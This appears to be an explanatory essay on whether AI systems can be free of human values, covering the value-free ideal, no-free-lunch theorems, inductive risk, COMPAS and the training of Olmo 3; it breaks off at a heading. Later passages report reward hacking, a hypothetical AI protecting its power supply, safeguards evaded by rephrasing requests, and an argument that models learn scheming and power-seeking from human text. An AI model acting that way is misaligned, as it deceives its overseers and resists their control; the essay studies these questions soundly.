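# Whether AI systems can be free of human values

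## What it would mean for an AI system to be free of human values

Philosophers of technology, computer scientists and artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers have all asked whether an AI system can be free of human values, often meaning different things by the question. A value, in the broad sense used here, is a standard for ranking some options above others. Honesty, winning at chess and a low rate of unpaid loans are all values in this sense. Some people want an impartial adviser and ask whether one could be built. Others fear that AI systems will learn rivalry and a desire to dominate from human writing, and ask whether training them without human input would prevent this.

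People tend to give one of two quick answers to whether AI systems can be free of human values. Some say they can, because AI is only mathematics and mathematics has no values. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took this view in a 2023 essay, writing that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Others say that AI systems must have values because people make them. Greenstein, Papapetrou and Mochaourab write in *Embedding Human Values into Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that the technologies we design are "value-laden whether we like it or not". A process or product is value-laden if it could not be as it is without some judgement about what matters.

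These answers are compatible, because Andreessen is talking about what goes on inside the machine, while Greenstein and colleagues are talking about how it came to be as it is. Andreessen more or less accepts both views. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him describing AI as "math – code – computers, built by people".

Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) make a more careful version of the "only mathematics" argument in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*. They define a value as something a person or group regards as important, and argue that a string of ones and zeros is not the kind of thing that can contain one. On their view, people attribute values to a larger system that includes the code, its designers, its users and everyone it affects. Their example is Iron Dome, the Israeli anti-missile system. Israelis may see it as defending Israeli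 lives, while others see it as a tool of hegemony. If Hamas finds a tactic that gets rockets past it, the values people attribute to it may change even if the code does not.

Whether an AI system can be free of human values depends largely on how values are defined. If values are things people care about, then code can't contain them, and no experiment could show otherwise. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) instead defines values as systematic preferences, meaning criteria for judging some options better than others. A program that reliably ranks one loan applicant above another has something like this. The broader definition is more useful for asking what training does to a system, but it is rather easy to meet, and meeting it implies nothing about feeling or awareness.

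### How developers make a language model

Much of the dispute concerns language models, the programs behind chat assistants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that the public knows little about how companies build the most advanced ones. More is known about Olmo 3, a smaller model, because the Allen Institute for AI published its training data, code and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows what kinds of decisions people have to make when they build a language model, though not what larger companies decided.

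The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The model is a huge collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If it gave probability p to the token that does come next, its error is −log p, which is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. An algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly, then repeats the process on more text. For Olmo 3, this covered nearly six trillion tokens. The error depends only on how well the model predicted the text, and is calculated the same way whether a sentence is kind or cruel.

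A lot depends on the training text, which people choose. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. They filtered out spam, adult sites, text that was not in English, and pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A program then sorted the pages into 24 topics and scored their quality by how closely they resembled sample texts, which included conversations between users and chatbots. The team chose the proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures and looking for the mixture with the best predicted average on a set of tests, which someone also had to pick. When removing personal information from academic documents, the team asked whether a document of that type was meant for the public. This is a sensible privacy rule, but the team could not have derived it from the documents themselves.

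After pretraining, the model continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as the same next-token training applied to pairs of prompts and responses. The smaller reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million such pairs, about 90,000 of them from safety datasets. Other language models, including DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote many of the responses. Researchers call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher and the one that learns from them the student. The Olmo 3 team removed responses that mentioned other developers or showed reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values".

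Developers often go on to train on preferences. In the common method, which *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) outlines, people rank a model's outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide the assistant's training. Ettinger and colleagues instead trained their reasoning model on pairs in which the preferred response came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller related model. People chose that rule but did not compare the individual responses.

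The last step in training Olmo 3 was reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes actions more likely when they earn a numerical reward. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a checker gives each a reward, and the size of the correction depends on that reward minus the group's average. If two responses out of eight are right and a right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. For mathematics, the checker compares the final answer with a reference answer. Open-ended conversation has no reference answer, so another language model scored the quality of each response from 0 to 1, following the team's instructions. At earlier steps, the researchers had also tested candidate versions with informal questions that they call "vibe-tests".

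A developer may then add software around the finished model, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests, and release them together as a product.

### Four places where values may lie

Someone looking for the values of such a system could be looking for any of four things.

Human values can enter an AI system through its makers' choices, such as which sites to block, which tests to use and what to reward. These choices, which one could in principle list, reflect the standards of developers and whoever pays them. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) warns that the phrase "human values" can make the values of the privileged few who produce AI look like everyone's.

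A model also has learned dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. In a language model they are stored in the weights, and they may come from millions of writers who never heard of the project. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) further distinguishes values that come from the training data from a system's own ability to choose between options. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, acquired dispositions its makers had not chosen. Within a day internet trolls had it posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Johnson and Verdicchio say the racism belonged to the system that included those users, not to the code. They are surely right that such messages need people to give them their meaning, but a program that has learned a tendency to produce them may well keep it after the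 users log off.

The stance of an answer is different again. It is the side the answer's text takes on a question, or the priority it gives one consideration over another. A developer can change it without changing the model's weights, for instance by instructing an assistant to decline political questions.

Finally, the effects of using an AI system can favour one group over another. Johnson and Verdicchio discuss an experiment by Lambrecht and Tucker with an online advertisement for jobs in science and engineering, worded to be gender-neutral. Fewer women than men saw it. Advertisers compete hard to reach young women, so showing them any advertisement costs more, and the delivery algorithm took price into account. The outcome could therefore favour men without anyone ranking men above women.

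Three familiar kinds of program differ greatly in these respects. The first is a chess engine. Its makers decided that it should win, and how much computing time a slightly stronger move is worth. Its disposition is to rank positions by the prospect of winning, a standard that people invented but that doesn't concern how to treat anyone. Its output is a move, which expresses no stance on anything outside the game. Its effects are slight when someone uses it at home, but larger when someone uses it to cheat at a tournament.

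A loan classifier, which predicts whether an applicant will repay, is a less clear case. Its makers decide what counts as default, which past loans to train it on, and how many sound applicants to turn away to avoid one bad debt (a trade-off philosophers discuss as inductive risk). If loan officers used to be harsh on applicants from one part of town, the classifier may learn to rank its residents lower, although nobody asked for that. Its output is a number, but a bank will treat that number as a judgment of someone's creditworthiness and use it to decide whether a family can borrow to buy a house.

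In a chat assistant, human values are present in all four places. Its makers chose the data, the examples and the rewards. The model picked up habits of politeness, deference and argument from what it read. When asked whether the state should tax inheritances, it has to favour a side, survey the sides or decline to answer, and each response implies a judgement about how open the question is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems, so a slant too small to notice in one conversation could still add up across users.

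The claim "This system is value-neutral" might therefore be close to true of the chess engine's output but plainly false of the choices behind it. Showing that values are present in one of the four places does not establish whether they are present in the others.

### Human in origin, human in content

In any one of these places, "human values" can mean standards that come from people or standards that resemble what people care about. The story of King Midas, which Heylighen retells, shows how the two can differ. Midas himself chose that everything he touched should turn to gold, and then could neither eat nor embrace his family. Heylighen also recounts two modern versions, in which people give a machine a goal and it produces a result that no one wants. In Nick Bostrom's, somebody programs a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the universe, including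 people, into paperclips. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's, a machine told to maximise happiness counts smiling faces and fills the universe with tiny smileys.

These are thought experiments, and critics have objected that a machine that mistook smileys for happiness would hardly count as intelligent. Heylighen rejects the paperclip scenario because, he argues, no physical computer could work out a realistic measure of value over all possible outcomes. The distinction still holds, because it doesn't depend on a catastrophe. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* describes reward hacking, in which an agent achieves its objective in a way its designers didn't intend. Even the mathematics checker for Olmo 3 allows a similar gap, because it checks the final answer and so gives a response that reaches it by bad reasoning the same reward as a sound one.

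An AI system's goals could also resemble ours without having come from us. A system trained without any human text might still protect its power supply, because staying in operation would help it achieve its other goals. Researchers call a goal pursued for the sake of other goals an instrumental goal. Heylighen doubts that language models have any such drive of their own, since they don't have to keep themselves alive as organisms do, but he thinks they absorb human values from text. Holding both views requires distinguishing between where a system's values come from and what those values are.

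### "Removed" and "necessarily"

If a developer says a model no longer has some value, several things may have happened. The developer may have kept the model from learning the value by leaving the relevant examples out of the training data. Ettinger and colleagues attempted this with a filter for Chinese political values, although it covered the post-training examples and not the web pages from pretraining. (Their list of filters names no other country's political values, so the removal involved a value judgement too.) Or the developer may have erased the value by changing the weights until the disposition is gone and neither cleverly worded prompts nor a little retraining brings it back. Or the disposition may still be there, and the developer has suppressed it or replaced it in ordinary use with some other standard.

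Erasing something from a model's weights and suppressing it can produce the same behaviour until someone tries to get around the suppression. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps, and that safeguards are easier to remove from models whose weights anyone can download. Good behaviour in everyday answers is therefore weak evidence that anything has been erased from the weights.

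The word "necessarily" can also be read in several ways. The claim that training necessarily puts values into a system could be a claim of logic, so that denying it would be a contradiction. One candidate is the claim that any learner must favour some generalisations over others that fit the same data, a tendency computer scientists call inductive bias. The claim about training could instead cover every practicable method. Perhaps nobody could ever assemble trillions of tokens with no trace of a human point of view, even though the idea isn't contradictory. Or it could cover only today's methods, such as those behind Olmo 3. A survey of existing models, however thorough, supports only this last and weakest reading. A proof about all possible learners would be far stronger, but it might leave entirely open whether any of them inherits a human taste for rivalry.

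Taken apart in this way, the question becomes several claims, and a person could consistently accept some and reject the rest:

1. Nobody can build a system that learns from data without making judgements about what matters.
2. A model that learns to predict human text acquires dispositions of the people who wrote it, including some that its makers never chose.
3. Developers can erase such dispositions from a model, and not merely suppress or replace them.
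4. A system with no human examples to learn from would still come to compete for resources, and might come to seek dominance, which means priority over others or control of them by rank, threat or force.
5. A system whose teachers were machines, animals or aliens would end up with different values from one that learned from people.
6. A mere tool, or a program that only predicts, can lack values of its own even if an agent that pursues goals cannot.
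7. An assistant can answer a contested question without favouring a side.

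## Whether a system can learn from data without value judgements

The first claim on that list is that nobody can build a system that learns from data without making judgements about what matters. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a similar question, whether scientists can keep their values out of their conclusions. Several philosophers have recently applied those arguments to machine learning, because learning algorithms, like scientists, draw general conclusions from limited data.

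### The value-free ideal

In the early twentieth century the sociologist Max Weber held that a scholar's values may decide which questions are worth asking but should not decide the answers. Philosophers call this kind of view the value-free ideal. Its defenders accept that a government may fund cancer research because it wants fewer people to die, and that a chemist may work late because she wants a prize. They ask only that such wishes play no part in drawing conclusions from the evidence.

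Defenders of value-free science welcome some values even when scientists draw conclusions from evidence. In 1977 Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, listed accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as standards for choosing between theories. Philosophers call these epistemic values, because they are supposed to serve the search for truth, and contrast them with non-epistemic values, which are moral, social or political. The ideal is therefore that scientists should use only epistemic values when they draw conclusions from evidence.

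The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (not the Johnson who wrote with Verdicchio) asks in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* whether a learning algorithm could meet this ideal even in principle. She sets aside the prejudices in the data and the commercial pressures on engineers, and argues that even a superhuman engineer immune to self-interest would have to rely on non-epistemic values. Her claim covers algorithms that work on real data and affect people's lives. She allows that one could imagine a program with no connection to human concerns.

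Her reasoning starts from induction, inferring something about unknown cases from known ones. The premises of an induction never guarantee its conclusion. The same data are therefore compatible with several conflicting conclusions, which philosophers call underdetermination, and whichever conclusion one draws may be false, which they call inductive risk. Critics of the value-free ideal have built an argument on each of these problems.

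### Why data alone are not enough

In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone trying to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. An adapted version of their example shows how underdetermination affects a learning algorithm.

Suppose a bank records whether each loan applicant has a job, owns a home and has borrowed before. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types of applicant. For simplicity, suppose also that applicants of a given type either all repay or all default. The bank has lent to five of the types. Three of these had jobs, and they repaid. The other two were home owners without jobs, and they defaulted.

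The bank has never lent to the remaining three types, who are all tenants. Type A has a job but has never borrowed, type B has no job but has borrowed before, and type C has no job and has never borrowed. Each type could repay or default, so there are again eight possibilities, and all eight fit the bank's records perfectly.

Here are three ways of learning from those records. The job rule predicts that people with jobs will repay and people without them will default. The contrary rule gives the recorded outcomes for the five known types but predicts the opposite of the job rule for any new type. The generous rule also gives the recorded outcomes for the known types, but predicts that everyone of a new type will repay. The table shows how many correct predictions, out of three, each rule makes about the new types.

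| What A, B and C in fact do | Job rule | Contrary rule | Generous rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| repay, repay, repay | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| repay, repay, default | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| repay, default, repay | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| repay, default, default | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| default, repay, repay | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| default, repay, default | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| default, default, repay | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| default, default, default | 2 | 1 | 0 |
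| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

Every rule's predictions about new types of borrower are right 50% of the time on average across the eight possibilities, because each new type repays in four of them and defaults in the other four.

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved much more general results of this kind, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. If one averages over all possible learning situations, giving each the same weight, all learning algorithms do equally well on unseen cases, and no better than random guessing.

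A learner that does better than guessing must therefore have an inductive bias towards some generalisations, and Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that no program could generalise without one. "Bias" is not a criticism here. The job rule has an inductive bias because it treats employment as the fact that matters, and that choice could not have come from the bank's records alone. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) similarly argues that machine learning does not let science draw conclusions without theory, because it too needs concepts or theories to get started.

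### What the theorems take for granted

Few people would lend money by the contrary rule, whatever its average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that the problem lies in the equal weights. Giving all eight possibilities the same weight assumes that each new type is as likely to default as to repay, whatever the bank has seen so far. In such a world nobody could learn from experience, so no method of learning would beat guessing. If each new type instead has an 80% chance of following the job rule, the job rule will be right 80% of the time on average, and the contrary rule 20%.

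Equal weights depend on how one describes the possibilities, even if one chooses them to avoid making assumptions. If the bank splits "default" into "pays late" and "never pays", equal weights lower the chance of repayment from one in two to one in three, although nothing about the applicants has changed.

Wolpert anticipated the complaint. He replied that anyone who prefers unequal weights has to justify them, and otherwise can't claim formal support for their favourite algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is on Wolpert, because he is the one claiming that all algorithms are equivalent. In their view, he needs to justify the equal weights, and even the assumption that possible worlds have weights at all.

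They keep a weaker claim, which needs no weights. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. If A defaults while B and C repay, the job rule gets everything wrong and the contrary rule gets everything right. This is enough to support Mitchell's point about bias, but it doesn't mean that all algorithms are equally good.

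Many standard algorithms need a model as well as data. A model here means a set of candidate rules. One common method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the rule in the set that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Theorists have proved that this rule will probably do nearly as well on new cases as the best rule in the set, if the set is not too rich, there are enough examples, and old and new cases come independently from the same source. The guarantee only compares rules within the set, so if they are all poor, the chosen rule will be poor too. Someone still has to choose the set, but the proof then gives them a reason to pick the rule with the fewest mistakes rather than the one with the most.

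### From an assumption to a value

This shows that a learner needs an assumption. But "people with jobs tend to repay" is a claim about the world and doesn't look like a moral or political value. Those who think learning algorithms must be value-laden need a further argument.

In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, Dotan (2020) argues from the no-free-lunch theorem that learning from data leaves a role for values. Without assumptions about the problem, all hypotheses have the same expected accuracy, so accuracy can't favour one over another. Choosing the simplest hypothesis instead would need a justification. Dotan's earlier outline, *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, defines epistemic values as rules of thumb that are supposed to make us more likely to choose a true theory. Simplicity would therefore have to lead to accurate theories, and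 without assumptions nobody can show that it does. Dotan concludes that non-epistemic values are the natural basis for the choice.

This argument is appealing partly because it rests on a theorem about all learning algorithms, which applies to every subject and doesn't depend on scientists being careless. Critics of the value-free ideal often rely instead on cases from politically charged subjects such as environmental science, and a defender can reply that some scientists are careless or that physics is different.

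Johnson reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She supposes that a defender of the value-free ideal will tell engineers to choose their assumptions using Kuhn's list, and she argues that nobody can draw a sharp line between the values on that list and non-epistemic ones. She takes this idea from the feminist philosopher of science Helen Longino and develops it further.

In what Johnson calls the justification argument, value judgements enter through the reasons for adopting a standard. Kuhn's list favours theories consistent with accepted ones. Longino considers the opposite standard, novelty. Feminists have a political reason to adopt it, since accepted theories have helped to oppress women. Longino argues that preferring consistency is political too, because it means choosing to leave that oppression as it is. Similarly, an engineer choosing between a simple statistical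 model and a flexible one will, if pressed for reasons, eventually mention what the program is for and who will use it.

In the constitutive argument, the standard itself takes on values from the society in which people apply it. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien. Its clinical trials did not account for average differences in metabolism between men and women, and in 1992 the US regulator approved the same recommended dose for both. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice the amount they should, and that many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson attributes the mistake to a preference for simplicity. The trial researchers assumed a single kind of body, and they assumed a man's because their society treats men as the standard case.

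The Ambien case may support Johnson's argument less than she wants. The assumption that one dose would suit everyone was false, and a scientist who cared only about the truth would have had good reason to test it. Social attitudes could well explain why the mistake lasted so long, but that would mean the researchers fell short of the value-free ideal, and Johnson herself accepts that such failures don't refute it.

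### Whether the step is too quick

In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg thinks that Dotan and Johnson both reach their conclusions too quickly, although he doesn't believe that machine learning is value-free. He first grants that it is value-laden in a trivial sense, because somebody always wants a learning system for some purpose and using it always affects people. The interesting question is what reasons engineers have for their choices.

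Engineers often make an assumption simply because they think it is true. In Sterkenburg's example, a chemist examines a sample of a salt and infers that every sample of it has the same crystal form. The sample alone doesn't establish this, so she relies on a principle that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. Her assumption goes beyond her data, but it is a belief about crystals and she holds it for epistemic reasons. The same is true of a bank's assumption that people with jobs will repay.

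This is also his answer to Dotan, who assumes that once accuracy has failed to separate the hypotheses, the only epistemic grounds left for choosing between them are other general virtues such as simplicity. But an engineer can assume something specific about the problem because she expects it to make the classifier accurate, and the engineer's reason then seems to be accuracy.

A sceptic could ask what ultimately justifies any belief about unseen cases. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nothing does, because every attempt to show that the future will resemble the past already relies on past experience. If Hume is right, epistemic reasons cannot ultimately justify such beliefs, but neither can any other kind of reason. Wanting a fairer society is no reason to think that salt crystals will keep their shape, and Sterkenburg points out that if it were, it would have solved Hume's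 problem. Johnson suggests that people have to stop asking for reasons somewhere, and that stopping is a practical decision. This is true of engineers meeting under a deadline, but it is less clear that every unsupported belief involves such a decision.

Sterkenburg then looks at a real system, a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits, using zip codes on mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. They built in the assumption that if a detector for some feature of a shape is useful in one part of the image, it will probably be useful in others. They made this assumption, which limits what the network can learn, because it is true of handwriting.

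Other choices had no such backing. The team wanted the network to make few mistakes, but the number of mistakes is a poor guide for training, because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves it the same. So they had the training algorithm reduce the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones. They also had to choose the network's random starting weights. Several options would have served the search for truth about equally well, and the team chose between them for convenience.

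Choices like these lead Sterkenburg to his main concession, that turning a theory of learning into a working algorithm inevitably involves judgements that are not purely epistemic. He leaves open whether convenience belongs in the same category as moral and social values. He also admits that designing an algorithm is hard to separate from deciding what problem it should solve, and social concerns plainly affect that decision.

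His concession is enough to support the claim that learning systems require value judgements, in the broad sense of "value" used so far. Someone who prefers an algorithm that trains in a week to one that trains in a year is judging that time matters. But this is a thin sort of value judgement, and people who fear that machines will absorb human prejudice or rivalry are not worried about the starting weights of a digit reader. Underdetermination proves that every learner needs an assumption, but not that the assumption has to come from a moral or political value.

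Convenience can have political effects, however. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) discuss the rise of deep learning, which uses large neural networks and took off after one succeeded in the 2012 ImageNet image-classification contest. They argue that this success also changed how researchers compare methods. If one method does better with a thousand examples and another with a million, which is better depends on how many examples the tester provides. After 2012, researchers increasingly ran their comparisons with plenty of data and computing power, the conditions in which deep learning does best. According to Dotan and Milli, comparing methods this way helps to centralise power and works against privacy and the environment. A researcher who reports only which method was most accurate may have no opinion on these issues, but the choice of test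 still favours some methods and the organisations that can afford them.

### The cost of being wrong

The argument from inductive risk doesn't depend on where a learner's assumptions come from. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave a classic version in 1953. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, which is an ethical matter. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their work as scientists.

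Johnson applies this to a program that detects human shapes. An accuracy of 75% would be annoying but acceptable if the program switches on the lights in an office, but it should be close to perfect if it stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. The two programs could have the same code and training data, and an engineer could not work out from any fact about either program how accurate it needs to be.

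For a simple yes-or-no decision, one can calculate how strong the evidence should be. Suppose that a bank has to decide whether to refuse an applicant whose probability of defaulting is p. It can make two kinds of mistake. It may refuse someone who would have repaid, which is a false alarm and costs F. Or it may lend to someone who defaults, which is a miss and costs M. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the bank refuses, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it lends, the expected cost is pM. Refusing is cheaper when

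(1 − p)F < pM.

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), and so the bank should refuse when

p > F / (F + M).

If the two mistakes are equally costly, the threshold is 1/2, and the bank should refuse anyone who is more likely to default than to repay. If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The bank should then refuse an applicant who has an 85% chance of repaying, even though the same evidence would justify a loan if the two mistakes were equally costly.

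The bank has to decide whose losses to count, and it can't learn this from repayment records, however many it has. Suppose it loses £900 on a default and misses £100 of profit when it turns away a sound applicant. That gives the threshold of 0.1. But the family that can't buy a house also loses something. If the bank valued that loss at £200, turning away a sound applicant would cost £300, and the threshold would rise to 300/1,200, or 0.25. An applicant with a 20% chance of defaulting would now get the loan.

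Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, adds that people treat scientists as authorities, so scientists have a duty not to be reckless or negligent in what they say. Johnson thinks this applies even more to learning programs, whose judgements can reach far more people than any one scientist's.

Her main case is COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined more than seven thousand uses of it and found that it wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate it did white defendants. Yet later analysis found that the scores were fair by another measure, because black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at about the same rate.

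Researchers have since proved that, outside trivial cases, a score cannot be fair in both ways when the groups reoffend at different rates. In one hypothetical example, 50 of the 100 people in group A and 20 of the 100 people in group B will reoffend. A score sorts everyone into high risk and low risk, and in both groups 60% of the high-risk people and 10% of the low-risk people will reoffend. This is possible only if the score marks 80 people in group A and 20 in group B as high risk. The high-risk class then includes 32 of the 50 people in group A who will not reoffend (64%), but only 8 of the 80 such people in group B (10%). The opposite mistake is more common in group B, where the score marks 8 of the 20 reoffenders as low risk (40%), compared with 2 of 50 in group A (4%).

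Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more. In Johnson's view, people who want equal rates of false alarms are arguing from inductive risk, since they think it especially harmful to mark an innocent black defendant as dangerous. Defenders of such programs also argue from risk, because they think judges without a score would be more biased. The figures are also open to question, because nobody has complete records of who commits crimes. Researchers use rearrest records instead, which partly reflect how the police treat different groups.

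### Reporting probabilities instead

A defender of the value-free ideal can accept the whole calculation about the bank and still deny that it affects science. The formula uses a probability and a pair of costs, and the scientist can report the probability while somebody else supplies the costs. Philosophers usually credit this reply to Richard Jeffrey, who argued in 1956 that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. As Sterkenburg notes, Jeffrey himself wrote that this view faced "great difficulties". COMPAS appears to fit this division of work well, since its developer describes the score as one step in an assessment and leaves the decisions about bail or treatment to people.

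Rudner had already answered this argument in 1953. A scientist who reports a probability of 0.2 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.2. That hypothesis could also be wrong, and the error could do harm, so the scientist still has to decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough.

Jeffrey's defenders reply that having a degree of confidence is not an act of acceptance. A scientist who is 20% confident of something is in a state of mind, and has made no decision that ethics could influence. Their opponents say that real scientists don't have exact probabilities in mind, so they have to calculate them with simplified models and choose to rely on the results. Johnson acknowledges that a computer might do better here than a person, since it can follow the rules of probability much more closely, but she points out that people also make choices when they build complicated statistical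 models, and that the effects of these choices can accumulate. Judges also change their rulings in response to risk scores, even when the developer says the scores are only advice. And most learning programs use probabilities to sort, label or block things, which requires a threshold.

Jeffrey's reply seems to work for the threshold itself. If a bank's model gives well-calibrated probabilities, the bank can change the costs it assigns to errors without changing the model. The reply is much weaker as a defence of the model, because somebody had to decide which facts to record, what counts as a default and when the estimates were good enough to use.

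### A language model's probabilities

Language models look like an ideal case for Jeffrey, because a probability for every possible next token is exactly what they produce. The error that training reduces also gives the model no incentive to exaggerate. Suppose that whenever a certain sentence appears in the training text, or corpus, the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, and "no" the rest, its average error is

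−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

The model's average loss is about 0.69 when q, the probability it gives to "yes", is 0.5, and about 0.76 when q is 0.9. The loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when q is 0.7, which matches the frequency of "yes" in the corpus. Nobody has to specify how bad it would be to be wrong about "yes".

But the 70% is a fact about one corpus. Suppose that "yes" follows the sentence 90% of the time in discussion forums and 20% of the time in encyclopaedias. In a corpus where the sentence comes equally often from both, the right probability is 55%. If only a tenth of its appearances come from forums, the right probability is 27%. A model trained on either corpus could be perfectly accurate about that corpus, so accuracy can't determine which corpus to use. Somebody has to choose the proportions, as the makers of Olmo 3 did. Even using all the text in existence would give the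 most influence to whoever writes the most, and somebody would have to judge that acceptable.

The measure of error also involves a choice, since it gives a dose of medicine the same weight as a joke. The weighting wouldn't matter for a model that could match its corpus perfectly, because the same probabilities would be best even if medical tokens counted ten times as much. Real models have limited capacity and training time, so the weighting can affect which mistakes remain. Equal weights are convenient and perhaps reasonable, but the search for truth doesn't require them. Sterkenburg makes the same point about the simple count of mistakes in classification.

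Rudner's point about accepting a probability also applies in practice to Olmo 3. More pretraining might have improved its probabilities a little, but would have used more money and electricity, so at some point people had to decide that the probabilities were good enough.

Someone must also decide how to use the model's probabilities, because they don't determine which word to output. In the example above, a program that always picks the most probable word will answer "yes" every time, while one that picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities will answer "no" three times in ten. The probability that "yes" comes next is also different from the probability that "yes" is true. If the sentence asks whether it is safe to take two medicines together, 70% is an estimate of what people write, and treating it as an estimate of how safe the combination is requires a further judgement.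 If developers turn the model into an assistant, post-training changes its probabilities, so they no longer simply match a corpus.

Jeffrey's division of labour is therefore a good description of one step in making a language model. Given a corpus and a measure of error, calculating the next correction to the weights requires no moral judgement. But people have to make judgements before and after that step that the calculation cannot replace.

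### Telling acceptable values from unacceptable ones

Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, would rather keep the value-free ideal, because he thinks its critics have no good answer to which values should be allowed. If non-epistemic values may help to justify a hypothesis, a drug company's interest in a favourable result seems to qualify as much as a patient's interest in safety. We would then have to accept funder bias, in which studies favour whoever paid for them, as legitimate science.

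Most philosophers who write about values in science disagree with Sikorski. He acknowledges that they have generally regarded the ideal as obsolete for the last thirty years, although several have recently begun to look at it more favourably. In *Project(ion) Management*, Barr and Bernhard also report that philosophers have declared the ideal dead, and that people keep trying to build a better version. They describe a 2024 proposal by Wendy Parker, in which the people involved in a project bring their aims and values to its planning and choose its epistemic features to suit. As Sterkenburg observes, such a proposal seems to need a boundary between setting a problem and solving it. That boundary is hard to find in machine learning, where, for example, the measure of error both defines success and guides the training.

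Douglas has proposed drawing the line by how people use a value. On this view, values may help to decide how much evidence is enough, but they may not stand in for evidence. A bank manager may demand strong evidence of repayment because defaults are expensive, but he may not lower his estimate of someone's chance of repaying because he dislikes their neighbourhood. This rules out wishful thinking and prejudice. It doesn't fully resolve the case of Sikorski's drug company, which could give little weight to undetected side effects and then declare its product safe on thin evidence. Objecting would require a moral argument that the company has weighed the side effects wrongly.

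Johnson welcomes this result. She doesn't expect one set of standards to suit every program, and suggests review boards for machine learning like those that oversee research in other sciences. People don't agree on which decisions such a board would need to make. Buchholz disputes, for certain settings, the common view that only non-epistemic values can settle how engineers should trade accuracy against having a model whose workings they can understand.

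### From the makers' choices to the model

Sikorski's worry, Johnson's review boards, and the arguments about convenience, costs and the choice of a corpus all concern people's decisions. They make a good case that somebody has to judge what matters whenever a learning system is built for real use, but we can infer little from them about what the finished system will be like. LeCun and his colleagues made many such judgements, and the network they built was disposed to sort images into ten classes, not to flatter people or compete with them.

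The no-free-lunch theorems imply that any learner, whoever made it, must have some inductive bias, but they don't require its assumptions to be human ones. Whether a trained model has human dispositions depends on what it has learned, and the theorems don't address what a model picks up from trillions of words that people wrote for one another.

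## How human dispositions may pass into a model through text

Much of what people write is about competition. Court records, football reports, office emails and many novels describe people who want a job, a title or a husband that someone else also wants. A model trained on trillions of words of such text might pick up some of this competitive attitude.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) take seriously the possibility that models learn to scheme from human text, although most of the paper criticises the evidence that AI systems scheme against people. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They point out that the training data contain accounts of people's many schemes to deceive others and gain power. Models can probably copy and generalise these schemes, as they do other kinds of planning, and post-training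 may hide the result without removing it.

In full, the argument has four premises:

1. Human text records competition, status-seeking and self-preservation.
2. A model has to model these things in order to predict the text well.
3. A model trained in this way tends to act on what it models.
4. Later training does not wholly undo this.

If all four are true, language models will tend to compete, seek status and protect themselves in some circumstances because people do. The conclusion is about learned dispositions, so it doesn't require that a model feel ambitious or afraid.

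### Learning about rivalry

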